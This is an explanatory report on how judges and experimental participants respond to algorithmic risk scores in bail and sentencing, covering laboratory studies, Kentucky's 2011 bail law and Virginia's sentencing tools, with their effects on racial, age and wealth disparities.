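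Race had no significant relationship with these departures once Green and Chen controlled for the other facts in the profile. Participants tended to rate risk higher than the tool did for defendants who were younger, faced violent charges or had long records. The tool's score already included all of these factors, so participants were counting them twice. Because Black defendants had longer records on average, this habit produced a racial difference without any reference to race, much like the judge who jails everyone rated moderate.

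In the same experiment, Green and Chen also measured how far the tool moved people from the average estimate of participants who had not seen it, and here they did find a difference by race. When the tool's figure was higher than that average, participants moved 68 percent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants. When it was lower, they moved about 60 percent of the way for both. Race was a significant factor in the upward moves even after the researchers accounted for the charge and the record. In these cases the tool raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a small difference that was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant.

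These participants could not tell when to disregard a score, although a common defence of risk assessment is that judges have the last word and can do so. The more confident they were in their own estimates, the less accurate they tended to be. Their opinion of the tool's fairness was also unrelated to the difference between its false positive rates for the Black and white defendants they had just assessed.

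A judge must also decide how much risk justifies jail. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a score also changes that decision. This is hard to test because asking people to estimate a defendant's risk makes them think more about risk. The researchers therefore had some participants estimate risk and others choose between release and detention for the same 300 defendants. In each group, only some people saw the tool's prediction, which was a percentage with no recommendation. The researchers used the first group's average estimates as a stand-in for the risk the second group perceived. The bail version had 1,040 participants, and another 1,100 took part in a version about government loans for home improvements.

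Participants who saw the tool detained 42.1 percent of defendants, compared with 44.5 percent among those who didn't. They also detained fewer people who would have caused no trouble. But the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants rose from 8.8 to 10.4 points on the researchers' main measure. The average rates reported for each race suggest a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.6 points, perhaps because the two calculations weight the cases differently. On those averages, the gap grew because detention fell more for white defendants, from 38.7 to 35.9 percent, than for Black defendants, from 47.7 to 45.5 percent. Bahl and colleagues estimated a similar pattern in real sentences in Broward County.

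Green and Chen traced part of this to the weight that participants gave to risk. Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the tool and by 2.39 with it. This change in weight cut the chance of detention by 6.3 points for a defendant whose risk participants put at 30 percent, and raised it by 8.7 points for one whose risk they put at 60 percent. Black defendants benefited less because their perceived risk was higher on average. In simulations that separated the change in weight from the tool's effect on the risk estimates, the change in weight alone widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 points, from 5.6 to 7.5.

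Participants who had seen the tool based their decisions more on risk than those who had not, but they didn't seem to notice, and they expressed less support for deciding that way. Selbst and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, the ripple effect trap, in which a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people who use it. A developer who modelled a judge's old habits would still mispredict the judge's decisions if the tool changed those habits.

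The loan results show why it is risky to judge a tool by how accurate it makes people's predictions. Seeing the tool lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent and made their estimates more accurate. They still rejected about as many applicants as before (23.1 percent, compared with 22.1 percent) because they had become less willing to accept a given level of risk.

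### An experiment with judges

Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan tested judges instead of the public, and looked at wealth instead of race. For *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), they randomly assigned 340 judges with sentencing experience to read one of four versions of a written case about a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge chose between probation, jail and prison. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Two of the four versions, one for each man, included a risk assessment, which was the same for both.

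According to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the study, the probability of incarceration without the risk assessment was 45.8 percent for the poorer defendant and 59.5 percent for the richer one. With it, the probabilities were 61.2 and 44.4 percent. The same information raised the poorer defendant's probability by about 15 points and lowered the richer one's by about as much, so the average stayed near 53 percent. A court that tracked only its overall use of jail and prison would have seen no effect.

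Skeem and her colleagues had tentatively expected the risk assessment to make no difference to the gap between rich and poor defendants. They suggest that poverty can make a defendant seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another, and that the assessment shifted the judges' attention from blame to risk. That is plausible, but the experiment measured sentences, not the judges' reasoning. The explanation also depends on sentencing, where blame is a proper consideration. Defendants at a bail hearing haven't been convicted, so there is less blame for poverty to reduce. The reversal may not happen at bail hearings, which the researchers didn't test.

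### Do hypothetical cases tell us anything about courts?

Participants in these experiments read a few lines of text and heard no prosecutor or defence lawyer. Their decisions sent nobody to jail, and they had no reason to fear a newspaper story about someone they had released. Most of Green and Chen's participants were white college graduates. A judge may see thousands of scores over several years and learn to rely on them more, or stop looking at them. Skeem and her colleagues deliberately wrote a case in which either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence, and they warn that their experiment may overestimate the effect. They expect wealth and risk scores to matter less in a real courtroom, where the judge has a fuller file and meets the people involved.

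Green and Chen accept that their results do not show how experts behave, but they give two reasons to take the results seriously. Earlier research found that judges have many of the same cognitive and racial biases as other people, and participants in similar experiments have behaved much like judges using real scores. Many bail hearings also last only a few minutes, so the experimental setting is less artificial than it sounds. Green and Chen propose such experiments as an early check, because by the time researchers can study a tool in court, judges have already used it on many defendants.

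The experiments are useful as an early check. They give good reason to reject the assumption that people will apply a calibrated, race-blind score evenly, and a guarantee based on scores alone needs that assumption or something like it. But researchers can't use them to predict how large a particular county's gap will be, or even whether it will grow. That depends on how often the county's judges override the score, which researchers have to measure in court, as they have in Kentucky and in a randomised trial in Dane County.

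### Leaving race out of the tool

The tools in Green and Chen's experiments, like the PSA, don't use race, so a court that applied one automatically would treat two defendants the same if they differed only in race. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show mathematically why this equal treatment may fail when a person makes the decision. In their model, the decision-maker wants to be accurate but starts with an exaggerated belief about the difference between two groups.

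In an example with invented numbers, a judge believes that, among defendants with similar records, the risk of missing court is 40 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. The true figures are 27.5 and 22.5 percent, and the groups are the same size. A tool that ignores group membership puts the risk at 25 percent for all of them. The judge learns that her estimates were too high on average, but she learns nothing about the difference between the groups. If she gives the tool's figure 80 percent of the weight, her average estimate falls from 30 to 26 percent. She therefore lowers both group estimates by 4 points, to 36 and 16 percent, which leaves the gap between them at 20 points.

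Now suppose the tool gives her a separate figure for each group. With the same weights, her estimates become 30 and 22 percent, and the gap falls to 8 points. In general, the gap that remains is:

(1 − w)δ + wΔ

Here δ is the gap she believed in, Δ is the true gap, and w is the weight she gives the data. The weight rises with the number of cases behind the prediction and with her own uncertainty, and it falls when individual outcomes vary more.

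| Gap between similar defendants in the two groups | Tool ignores group | Tool gives a figure for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Court applies the prediction automatically | 0 points | 5 points |
| Judge combines it with her own belief | 20 points | 8 points |

The tool that ignores group membership is the worse choice for this judge, although a developer who tested the two tools without a judge would choose it. With enough data, the separate figures also make her estimates more accurate, so she can reduce the gap without losing accuracy.

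The result depends on the judge overestimating the difference and being willing to change her mind. It also assumes that recorded outcomes are accurate, so separate figures for new arrests would pass on to the judge any gap that policing helped create. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge there may be other reasons to keep protected characteristics out of a prediction, and those reasons are strong in criminal justice. Their model is better read as a warning about race-blind tools than as an argument for including race in them.

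In an experiment whose results they describe as preliminary, they also asked 1,241 people to predict how well others had done on a short mathematics test, given each test-taker's age, gender and education. Participants also saw an average score for similar test-takers, calculated either for men and women together or separately by gender. Women had done better than men overall. Participants who saw the combined averages predicted that women had done worse, while those who saw separate averages predicted no clear difference.

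The experiment supports the broad claim that a blind prediction can leave mistaken beliefs in place, but it gives much weaker support to the specific mechanism in the model. The model is about differences in how people are rated when they are alike in everything but their group. Participants given the combined averages rated men and women of similar age and education about equally. Those given separate averages rated the women higher, which was closer to the truth but made the difference larger.

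### Changing what the decision-maker sees

If the trouble comes from how people respond to a score, a court might try presenting the score differently. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, compared six formats in a bail experiment with 1,156 participants. One group saw no score, and another saw only the number. Of the other four groups, one started with the tool's figure already filled in, one made their own estimates before seeing the score, one read which facts had raised or lowered the score, and one learned after each estimate what the defendant had actually done. Participants were most accurate when they made their own estimate first and then revised it. Green and Chen had hoped that listing the facts behind a score would stop people from counting those facts twice, but they found racial bias in how participants responded to the tool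 under every format that showed a score, including the one that listed the facts.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) reported a more hopeful result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how ethnically biased the AI was. The case profiles came from the Broward County data, but the researchers copied each criminal history across races and sexes so that being Black was no longer associated with a longer record. Participants showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity when they had the recommendation and chart than when they decided alone.

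The chart may account for only a little of the gain in fairness. The recommendations were balanced by design, and adding the chart made decisions only marginally fairer than the balanced recommendations did alone. A random number generator produced the bias figures in the charts, so Daish and colleagues tested how people react to a warning, not whether the warning was right. In a real court, criminal records do differ by race, so the habit of counting a record twice would have more effect than it could in this experiment.

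Selbst and colleagues, who have less confidence in display, recommend that developers model at least one social element, such as the judge's response, and state which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and divides an algorithm's surroundings into operational, organisational and institutional frames. In a bail court, these might correspond roughly to the hearing, the court's procedures and the law. Each could change the detention rate even if the formula stayed the same.

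Selbst and colleagues also suggest pilot studies, before a court fully adopts a tool, to find out whether judges follow it. A pilot would let a county estimate a and b for each group and calculate the gap in detention, instead of inferring it from the recommendations. The estimate could still go out of date. The sociologist John Law, whose work they draw on, warned that the parts of such a system can always shift. In a county that elects its judges, one election could change the override rates.

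## Kentucky: mandatory scores and a default of release

In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in every bail decision and made release without cash bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Researchers had already tested the tool's predictions. One agency runs pretrial services in all 120 counties and keeps the records, so economists could later compare judges' decisions with the law's recommendations.

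### What the validations tested

Austin, Ocker and Bhati (2010), in *Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument Validation*, tested a 13-question version of the state's checklist and found that its three risk levels were strongly associated with how often released defendants missed court or were arrested again. Kentucky's court administrators publicised the result in June 2011, just as the new law took effect. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a group that campaigned for bail reform, cited the study as evidence that risk assessment tools work, but noted that failure rates are typically low even among people rated high risk.

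Under the new law, judges had to use a slightly different version from the one the researchers had tested. In March 2011, Kentucky dropped a question about whether a reference would vouch for the defendant, changed the points for seven other questions, and moved the start of the high-risk band from 13 points to 14. The Albright study of recommendations sets out both versions and traces the new points to the 2010 report.

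*Race & Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a short brief covering about 46,000 Black and white defendants, reprints the risk levels by race from the 2010 data.

| | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 49.0% | 43.1% | 7.9% |
| White defendants | 53.3% | 38.9% | 7.8% |

These figures show how often defendants got each level, not whether the levels were equally accurate for both groups. If judges had always followed a rule of releasing everyone rated low or moderate, the rule would have released 92.1 percent of Black defendants and 92.2 percent of white defendants. A legislator who looked only at this table would therefore have expected almost no racial disparity in release.

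In 2018, researchers revalidated the PSA, the checklist's successor, in Kentucky and tested whether its scores predicted outcomes the same way for Black and white defendants. This kind of test can't show whether two defendants who both score 4 get the same bail.

State data in the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* suggest that the PSA does separate people by risk. About 79 percent of people released before trial came to court, compared with 63 percent of those rated most likely to miss it. Of those released in 2018, 89 percent had no new charge before trial, compared with 76 percent of those rated at higher risk of reoffending. Even in the higher-risk groups, most people came to court and had no new charge. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody knows whether the people judges kept in jail would have done as well.

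### House Bill 463

Kentucky's jail and prison population grew by 45 percent between 2000 and 2010, more than three times the national average, according to *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright 2019). The legislature was worried about the cost and passed House Bill 463 to reduce detention. The law took effect on 8 June 2011.

The law required Kentucky judges to consider a defendant's risk level during the telephone call in which they set bail. Pretrial officers had previously been free to leave it out of the conversation. The law also made non-financial release the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, but recommended nothing for those rated high.

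Judges could still override the default. They only had to give the pretrial officer a reason, and a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough.

The default was much more lenient than existing practice. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money in only 32 percent of them. Albright calculates that a cut-off that matched what judges were already doing would have recommended release only for scores below 4, whereas the legislature recommended it for scores below 14. A defendant with no verified local address and one earlier misdemeanour conviction has 4 points. Either cut-off would have been consistent with the 2010 validation, because the choice between them depends on how much risk the state will accept.

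### Bail changed more than release

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018), a study of about 1.03 million Kentucky criminal cases, provided the first detailed evidence on the law's effects. Megan Stevenson, one of the researchers behind the Harris County estimates, calculated the trend in each outcome before June 2011 and measured how far the outcome departed from it afterwards.

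This method is valid only if nothing else changed at the same time. House Bill 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. If fewer people with minor charges reach a judge, the average case becomes more serious, and release rates can fall even if judges treat each kind of case as they did before. Albright avoids this problem in her later work by excluding the affected offences from her data.

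The share of defendants granted non-financial release jumped by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, according to The Intercept (2020), a news site that interviewed Stevenson. The increase was larger among defendants rated low or moderate risk, the groups to which the default applied.

The share of defendants who got out of jail rose much less. Cash bail keeps people in jail only if they can't pay it. Suppose a law moves 13 of every 100 defendants from cash bail to non-financial release, and 10 of those 13 would have found the money anyway. Bail has become fairer to those 10, who keep their money, but only three more people go home. An official who counted non-financial releases would report a success about four times as large as one who counted the additional people released from jail.

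Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose, perhaps partly because more people were free and partly because some who would have been free anyway no longer had a deposit to lose. Kentucky did not see what supporters of risk assessment had promised, which was more releases with no increase in crime or missed court dates.

Stevenson calculated that judges would have released 90 percent of defendants immediately without cash bail if they had always followed the default, but they released only 29 percent this way.

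By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial rise in non-financial release had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways". Her evidence for this reversal is less secure than her evidence for the jump in June 2011, when the law took effect. A sudden change in that month is hard to attribute to anything but the law. Over five years, however, many other things can affect bail decisions, and a trend fitted to the years before 2011 becomes a less reliable guide to what would have happened without the law.

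In 2013, in the middle of this decline, Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Arnold Foundation had developed. The foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) reported that crime among released defendants had since fallen by close to 15 percent, while the share of defendants released had risen. Stevenson later rejected the claim, and six months of before-and-after figures were weak evidence for it anyway.

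A later Kentucky programme suggests how much judges' overrides mattered. It automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43 percent and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Because the programme covered only low-level cases, these figures can't be used to predict what full compliance with House Bill 463 would have done. They do show that detention in Kentucky can fall substantially when release doesn't depend on a judge's agreement, though missed appearances also rise.

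### A racial gap between counties

After the law, white defendants' chances of release improved more than Black defendants' across the state. Stevenson found that this was because judges in rural counties, where most defendants are white, changed their decisions more than judges elsewhere did. She found that judges had not begun to treat Black and white defendants in the same place more differently. Once she allowed each local court to have its own trend, the change in racial disparity disappeared.

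An example with two invented counties shows how this can happen. In each county, judges release Black and white defendants at the same rate, both before and after the law.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released before | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 900 | 100 | 40% | 60% |
| Urban county | 500 | 500 | 40% | 45% |

Before the law takes effect, judges release 40 percent of both white and Black defendants. Afterwards, the rural county releases 540 white defendants and the urban county releases 225, for a total of 765 out of 1,400, or about 55 percent. The rural county releases 60 Black defendants and the urban county releases 225, for a total of 285 out of 600, or 47.5 percent. Everyone's chance of release has improved and no judge treats anyone differently because of race, but there is now a statewide gap of about 7 percentage points between white and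 Black defendants.

Kentucky's population makes such an effect likely. In more than half of its counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30 percent are, according to a March 2024 version of the Albright paper. Every county had the same formula and default, but how much the default changed bail depended on the local judge. This variation runs counter to the hope, described by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), that risk assessment tools will standardise decisions.

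Whether the result is unfair depends on the comparison. A Black defendant in the urban county gets the same treatment as a white defendant arrested there on the same night. But a state law meant to reduce detention has mostly benefited places where few Black defendants live, which leaves the state's Black population worse off than if judges everywhere used the default equally. Training judges to treat similar defendants alike would not narrow the gap in the example, since they already do. The gap would close only if judges in the urban county used the default as often as judges in the rural one.

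Stevenson measured change over time, so her result doesn't show that judges within a county treated Black and white defendants equally. If a county's judges released white defendants more readily than similar Black defendants in 2010 and still did so by the same margin in 2012, she would have found no effect of the law.

### Overrides at the same risk level

Alex Albright's initial conclusion about individual judges under the same law was less reassuring. Her 2019 conference slides cover 383,080 initial bail decisions for male defendants between July 2009 and June 2013. The racial disparity in non-financial release grew after the law took effect, and differences in risk level did not explain it. Judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants at the same risk level.

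She then tested three possible reasons: Black and white defendants at the same risk level might have different charges or records, they might come before different judges, or the same judge might treat them differently in the same month. Adjusting for the charges and the defendants' characteristics made little difference. Comparing defendants who had the same judge in the same month removed most of the growth in disparity among low-risk defendants, as Stevenson's county explanation would predict, but the disparity remained among moderate-risk defendants.

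Albright called this "suggestive evidence" that the same risk level may lead a judge to make different predictions for Black and white defendants. Judges set bail by telephone, but they could have known a defendant's race from the forms they received at the time. The pretrial officers don't seem to have mentioned race on the calls, and the state has since removed it from the forms.

The two studies may differ for several reasons. Stevenson looked at whether defendants got out of jail, while Albright looked at whether judges required money bail. A gap in bail need not produce an equal gap in release if some defendants pay. Albright also separated moderate-risk from low-risk defendants, and a pattern limited to one group can disappear in combined data. Finally, the moderate band is wide, covering scores from 6 to 13 under the March 2011 checklist, and Black defendants in it may have had higher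 scores on average. Albright's 2019 analysis adjusted for criminal history, which should capture much of that difference but perhaps not all.

Albright's 2024 version deals with this last problem by comparing defendants with the same exact score. It covers March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist did not change, and includes women. Before the law, 30 percent of Black defendants and 31 percent of white defendants rated low or moderate were granted release without money bail. The default then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed the default, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get release without money bail, because they more often had high scores. In practice they were 9.3 points less likely.

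The statewide gap was large, and the scores explained only about a third of it. Most of it again came from differences between judges. When Albright let the law's effect vary by judge, the difference between its effects on white and Black defendants shrank by 75 percent, from 8 points to about 2, and was no longer statistically significant.

For every 10-point increase in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the judge's response to the default was 4.1 points weaker. That implies a difference of about 12 points between a judge with 5 percent Black defendants and one with 35 percent, compared with an average effect of about 15 points.

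The later version mostly supports Stevenson. It doesn't quite refute the 2019 result, because this test combines low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, which could obscure a gap confined to the moderate group. But the claim that individual judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants rests mainly on conference slides, and its author presented it cautiously. The April 2025 version of her paper omits the analysis by race.

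### The effect of the recommendation alone

Kentucky is unusual because most judges already knew defendants' risk levels before the state began recommending what to do about them. Most courts adopt a tool's predictions and recommendations together, so nobody can tell which changed judges' decisions. The 2025 version of Albright's paper uses about 131,000 cases to estimate the recommendation's separate effect on decisions.

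Her broadest comparison is between defendants rated low or moderate, who gained a recommendation in June 2011, and those rated high, who did not. In the first group, release without money rose about 15 points from 31 percent, an increase of about 50 percent. There was no similar rise in the second group. The first group's rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13, so it wasn't limited to doubtful cases.

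She compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, those with 13 points, the top of the moderate band, and those with 14, the bottom of the high band. After the law, the rate of release without money differed by 12.7 percentage points across that cut-off. The recommendation can't explain the whole difference, because the judge also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other. In addition, about 60 percent of defendants just above the cut-off had an earlier felony conviction, compared with about 40 percent of those just below it.

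Both of those differences existed before the law, when there was no recommendation and the jump at the cut-off was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the later jump leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. Among defendants with a score of 14, judges released 16 percent without money bail, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 percent.

A complication is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Some had not done so before, so in their cases the level and the recommendation were both new. To estimate how many cases this affected, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label has the same influence whenever a judge considers it, judges were using it in about 80 percent of cases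 (7.9/9.9) before the law.

In the other 20 percent, some of the apparent effect of the recommendation may really be the effect of hearing the label. The recommendation's own effect is then:

R = 6.2 − 0.2L

Here L is the effect, in percentage points, of hearing "high" instead of "moderate". Albright can't observe L directly, but the 6.5-point jump from before the law puts bounds on it. If the felony records had no influence on judges, the label caused the whole jump. Judges used the label in only 80 percent of cases, so L would be 6.5/0.8, or 8.1. If the felony records explained the whole jump, L would be zero. R therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which gives her estimate of a 30 to 40 percent increase in marginal cases.

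An earlier version gave 50 percent for these cases, and McKay repeats that figure. The lower range is better, but it is less exact than it looks because it allows for uncertainty about L and not for chance variation in the data. Albright had less than three months of cases from before the law, and the difference between the 7.9- and 9.9-point jumps is not statistically significant, so the share of judges who already used the levels could easily have been higher than 80 percent.

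She also checked people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero. They had no earlier convictions, missed hearings or pending cases. Before the law, judges released 66 percent of them without requiring money, and the recommendation raised that rate by about 15 points. Better prediction is unlikely to explain the increase, since judges would not need a formula to see that these defendants were low risk.

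Evidence from other decisions fits this result. Albright cites a study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, which found that arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guideline recommendations affected sentences, whether they made the recommendation too high or too low. She also cites David Hausman's finding that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

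Even with the 40 percent increase, judges granted the recommended release without money to fewer than three in ten defendants with a score of 13. Albright's data end in June 2013, while Stevenson's evidence of a return to old habits runs to 2016, so the size of the effect in the first two years may be a poor guide to its size later.

### Blame as an explanation

If judges already knew the risk levels, a recommendation based on those levels gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright argues that it affected their decisions by reducing the blame they would face for a mistake. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the error, but if the judge was following the legislature's recommendation, some of the blame goes to the legislature.

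In her model, a judge who sets cash bail risks being responsible for a needless detention, and a judge who grants non-financial release risks a visible failure. The judge sets cash bail when:

(chance of failure) × (cost of blame) > (chance of detention) × (cost of detention)

Suppose that half of defendants given cash bail can't pay it, that detaining someone brings the judge 1 unit of discomfort or criticism, and that a visible failure brings 5. Setting cash bail then brings an expected 0.5 units, so the judge sets it whenever the chance of failure is above 10 percent. If the recommendation reduces the blame for a failure to 2.5 units, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The judge now releases, without cash bail, a defendant with a 15 percent risk, even though the judge's estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

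The model explains why a recommendation would matter to judges who already had the prediction, and why judges did not change their decisions about high-risk defendants, where the law did not protect them from blame for a release. It also suggests that a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain would attract more blame than if there had been no recommendation, so a table that readily recommends detention could increase detention even where the scores are accurate.

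Albright's data can't separate blame from other reasons to follow a default. Some judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have followed the default to avoid giving a reason, though that took only two words on the telephone. All of these motives would produce the same rise in non-financial release for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges have said in public that the law forced them to release people, which supports the blame explanation but doesn't show how much of the effect it accounts for.

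Blame might also explain the difference between counties. Kentucky elects the judges who set bail, and in 2024 Albright suggested that judges in racially mixed counties may expect less political protection from the default. When she tested other explanations by adding data on judges' experience, race and gender, on contested elections, and on local crime, the link between Black defendants and a weaker response stayed about as large. It was no longer statistically significant once she also accounted for whether a county was rural, so city judges may have used the default less for reasons unrelated to defendants' race.

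## Virginia: risk scores at sentencing

Virginia's courts use risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. Unlike a bail judge, a sentencing judge may punish a defendant for what he has done. Virginia is still useful for understanding bail because its detailed sentencing records let researchers follow judges' use of a score for 15 years. Megan Stevenson, who studied Kentucky's bail law, and the economist Jennifer Doleac analysed these records in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). They report that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Their 2019 working paper of the same title gives more detail, and some of its results differ.

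### Two tools with opposite purposes

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state also set a goal of keeping 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. The new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission designed a risk assessment tool to identify these offenders and introduced it statewide on 1 July 2002.

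The Commission built the nonviolent tool from the records of 1,500 offenders. It predicts whether someone will get a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. It scores people on their offence, age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. The tool applies to people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. If the score is below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommends "Alternative Punishment", which Stevenson and Doleac call diversion. This usually means probation, but for someone whose guideline sentence is longer than 12 months it can mean a shorter term in jail. If the score is above the cut-off, the guideline sentence doesn't change.

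The sex offender tool, introduced a year earlier, allows longer sentences. It raises the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, depending on which of three cut-offs the offender's score reaches. If the range ended at 10 years, a judge could impose up to 15, 20 or 40 years and still comply with the guidelines.

Judges don't have to follow either tool. They must give a written reason for a sentence outside the guideline range, but the tools only widen that range, so a judge can reject a recommendation for diversion without explanation. Prosecutors also have a large influence, because most convictions come from guilty pleas and the two sides often agree on a sentence after seeing the risk score. When Stevenson and Doleac write about "judges", they mean the combined effect of judges and prosecutors.

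Virginia still uses both tools, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*. In 2013 the state removed employment and marital status from the nonviolent tool, and Stevenson and Doleac found no resulting change in sentences, racial disparities or reoffending.

### What changed when the scores arrived

Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants just above and just below the nonviolent cut-off. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article puts the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, when the average sentence was 10.7 months. Defendants on the two sides had similar ages, records and guideline sentences, so the recommendation almost certainly influenced judges. But judges diverted only 44 percent of the defendants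 the tool recommended for diversion, and they also diverted 16 percent of the others.

To test whether the tool changed the total number of people in custody, which a jump at the cut-off can't show, Stevenson and Doleac measured how sentences changed after July 2002 for defendants who were eligible for a score and subtracted the change for those who were not. Anything that affected all felony cases, such as judges becoming harsher, should cancel out. The published version uses about 65,000 cases from the two years before and the two years after. The incarceration rate for eligible defendants rose by 1 percentage point relative to the others, which was not statistically significant. In their 2018 brief, they reported that the diversion rate fell from 34 to 33 percent, although full compliance could have raised it by up to a quarter.

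The tool therefore did not make sentencing more lenient overall, even though it recommended only leniency. Stevenson and Doleac explain this by arguing that judges also treated an empty recommendation box as a signal. About a third of the scored defendants got the recommendation. If the recommendation raised their chance of avoiding custody by 6 percentage points, a fall of 3 points among the other two thirds would cancel the gain. The working paper supports this account with estimates of the scores defendants would have had before the tool existed. After July 2002, sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest.

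Reoffending did not fall, although it should have, even with the same number of people in custody, if judges were locking up riskier people and sparing safer ones. About 16 percent of eligible defendants had a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing. The working paper found that the tool raised this rate by a statistically significant 1 percentage point or so. The estimate in the published version is 0.8 points and not significant, but it is about 1 point and significant when the sample covers more years.

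In January 2024, after the journal had accepted the article, Stevenson wrote on social media that the results rule out even small falls in reoffending. That is true for convictions, where the margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 0.3 percentage points. The results for new felony charges are less precise and do not rule out a fall of about 1 percentage point, though the base rate is much higher, at around 40 percent. The working paper also included weak evidence that charges fell over five to seven years, but this no longer appears in the published appendix.

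Judges in Virginia, like those in Kentucky, used risk scores less over time. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. Judges diverted 45 to 50 percent of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35 to 40 percent by 2017. They may have found the scores unhelpful, or the effects of training and novelty may have worn off.

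### Youth as a risk and as a reason for leniency

Being under 30 adds 13 points to the nonviolent risk score used from 2002, while five or more prior incarcerations add only 9. Among defendants with the same guideline sentence, those aged 23 or older were 15 percentage points more likely than younger ones to be rated low risk.

Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, on the view that young people are more impulsive, more easily led by their friends and likely to grow out of crime. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), which discusses work by Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin, describes a hypothetical judge sentencing a young woman whom a tool labels high risk. The judge knows little about the scoring except that it is "evidence-based". If most of her points come from her age, the label makes her youth count against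 her when it would otherwise have counted in her favour, and the judge may not notice.

Virginia's judges seem to have made some allowance for youth. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, both above and below the cut-off. The tool still made young people worse off. After its introduction, their incarceration rate rose by about 4 percentage points and their sentences became about 12 percent longer, both relative to older defendants.

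In a working paper, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. They estimated that incarceration of young defendants would have risen by about 15 points relative to older defendants, instead of the actual 4. On this evidence, judges prevented most of the disparity that strict use of the tool would have created.

The size of that effect depends on how full compliance is defined, since the tool makes no recommendation for people above the cut-off. The published appendix includes four definitions. The table gives changes in the incarceration rate in percentage points. The age and race figures in the last row come from the working paper.

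| Treatment of low-risk defendants | Treatment of high-risk defendants | All eligible | Under 23, relative to older | Black, relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No custody | Actual sentence | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| No custody, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines recommend prison | Actual sentence | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| No custody, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines recommend prison | Average sentence for their score and guideline sentence | +5 | +11 | −2 |
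| No custody | Average sentence for their score and guideline sentence | −7 | +16 | +1 |
| **What judges did** | | +1 | +4 | −1 |

Incarceration falls in three of the four versions, so the published article counts less incarceration as a benefit of strict adherence. The increase in the third version is probably an artefact. The simulation counts nearly everyone above the cut-off as incarcerated, including the 16 percent whom judges diverted, because an average sentence is above zero if even one similar defendant went to jail.

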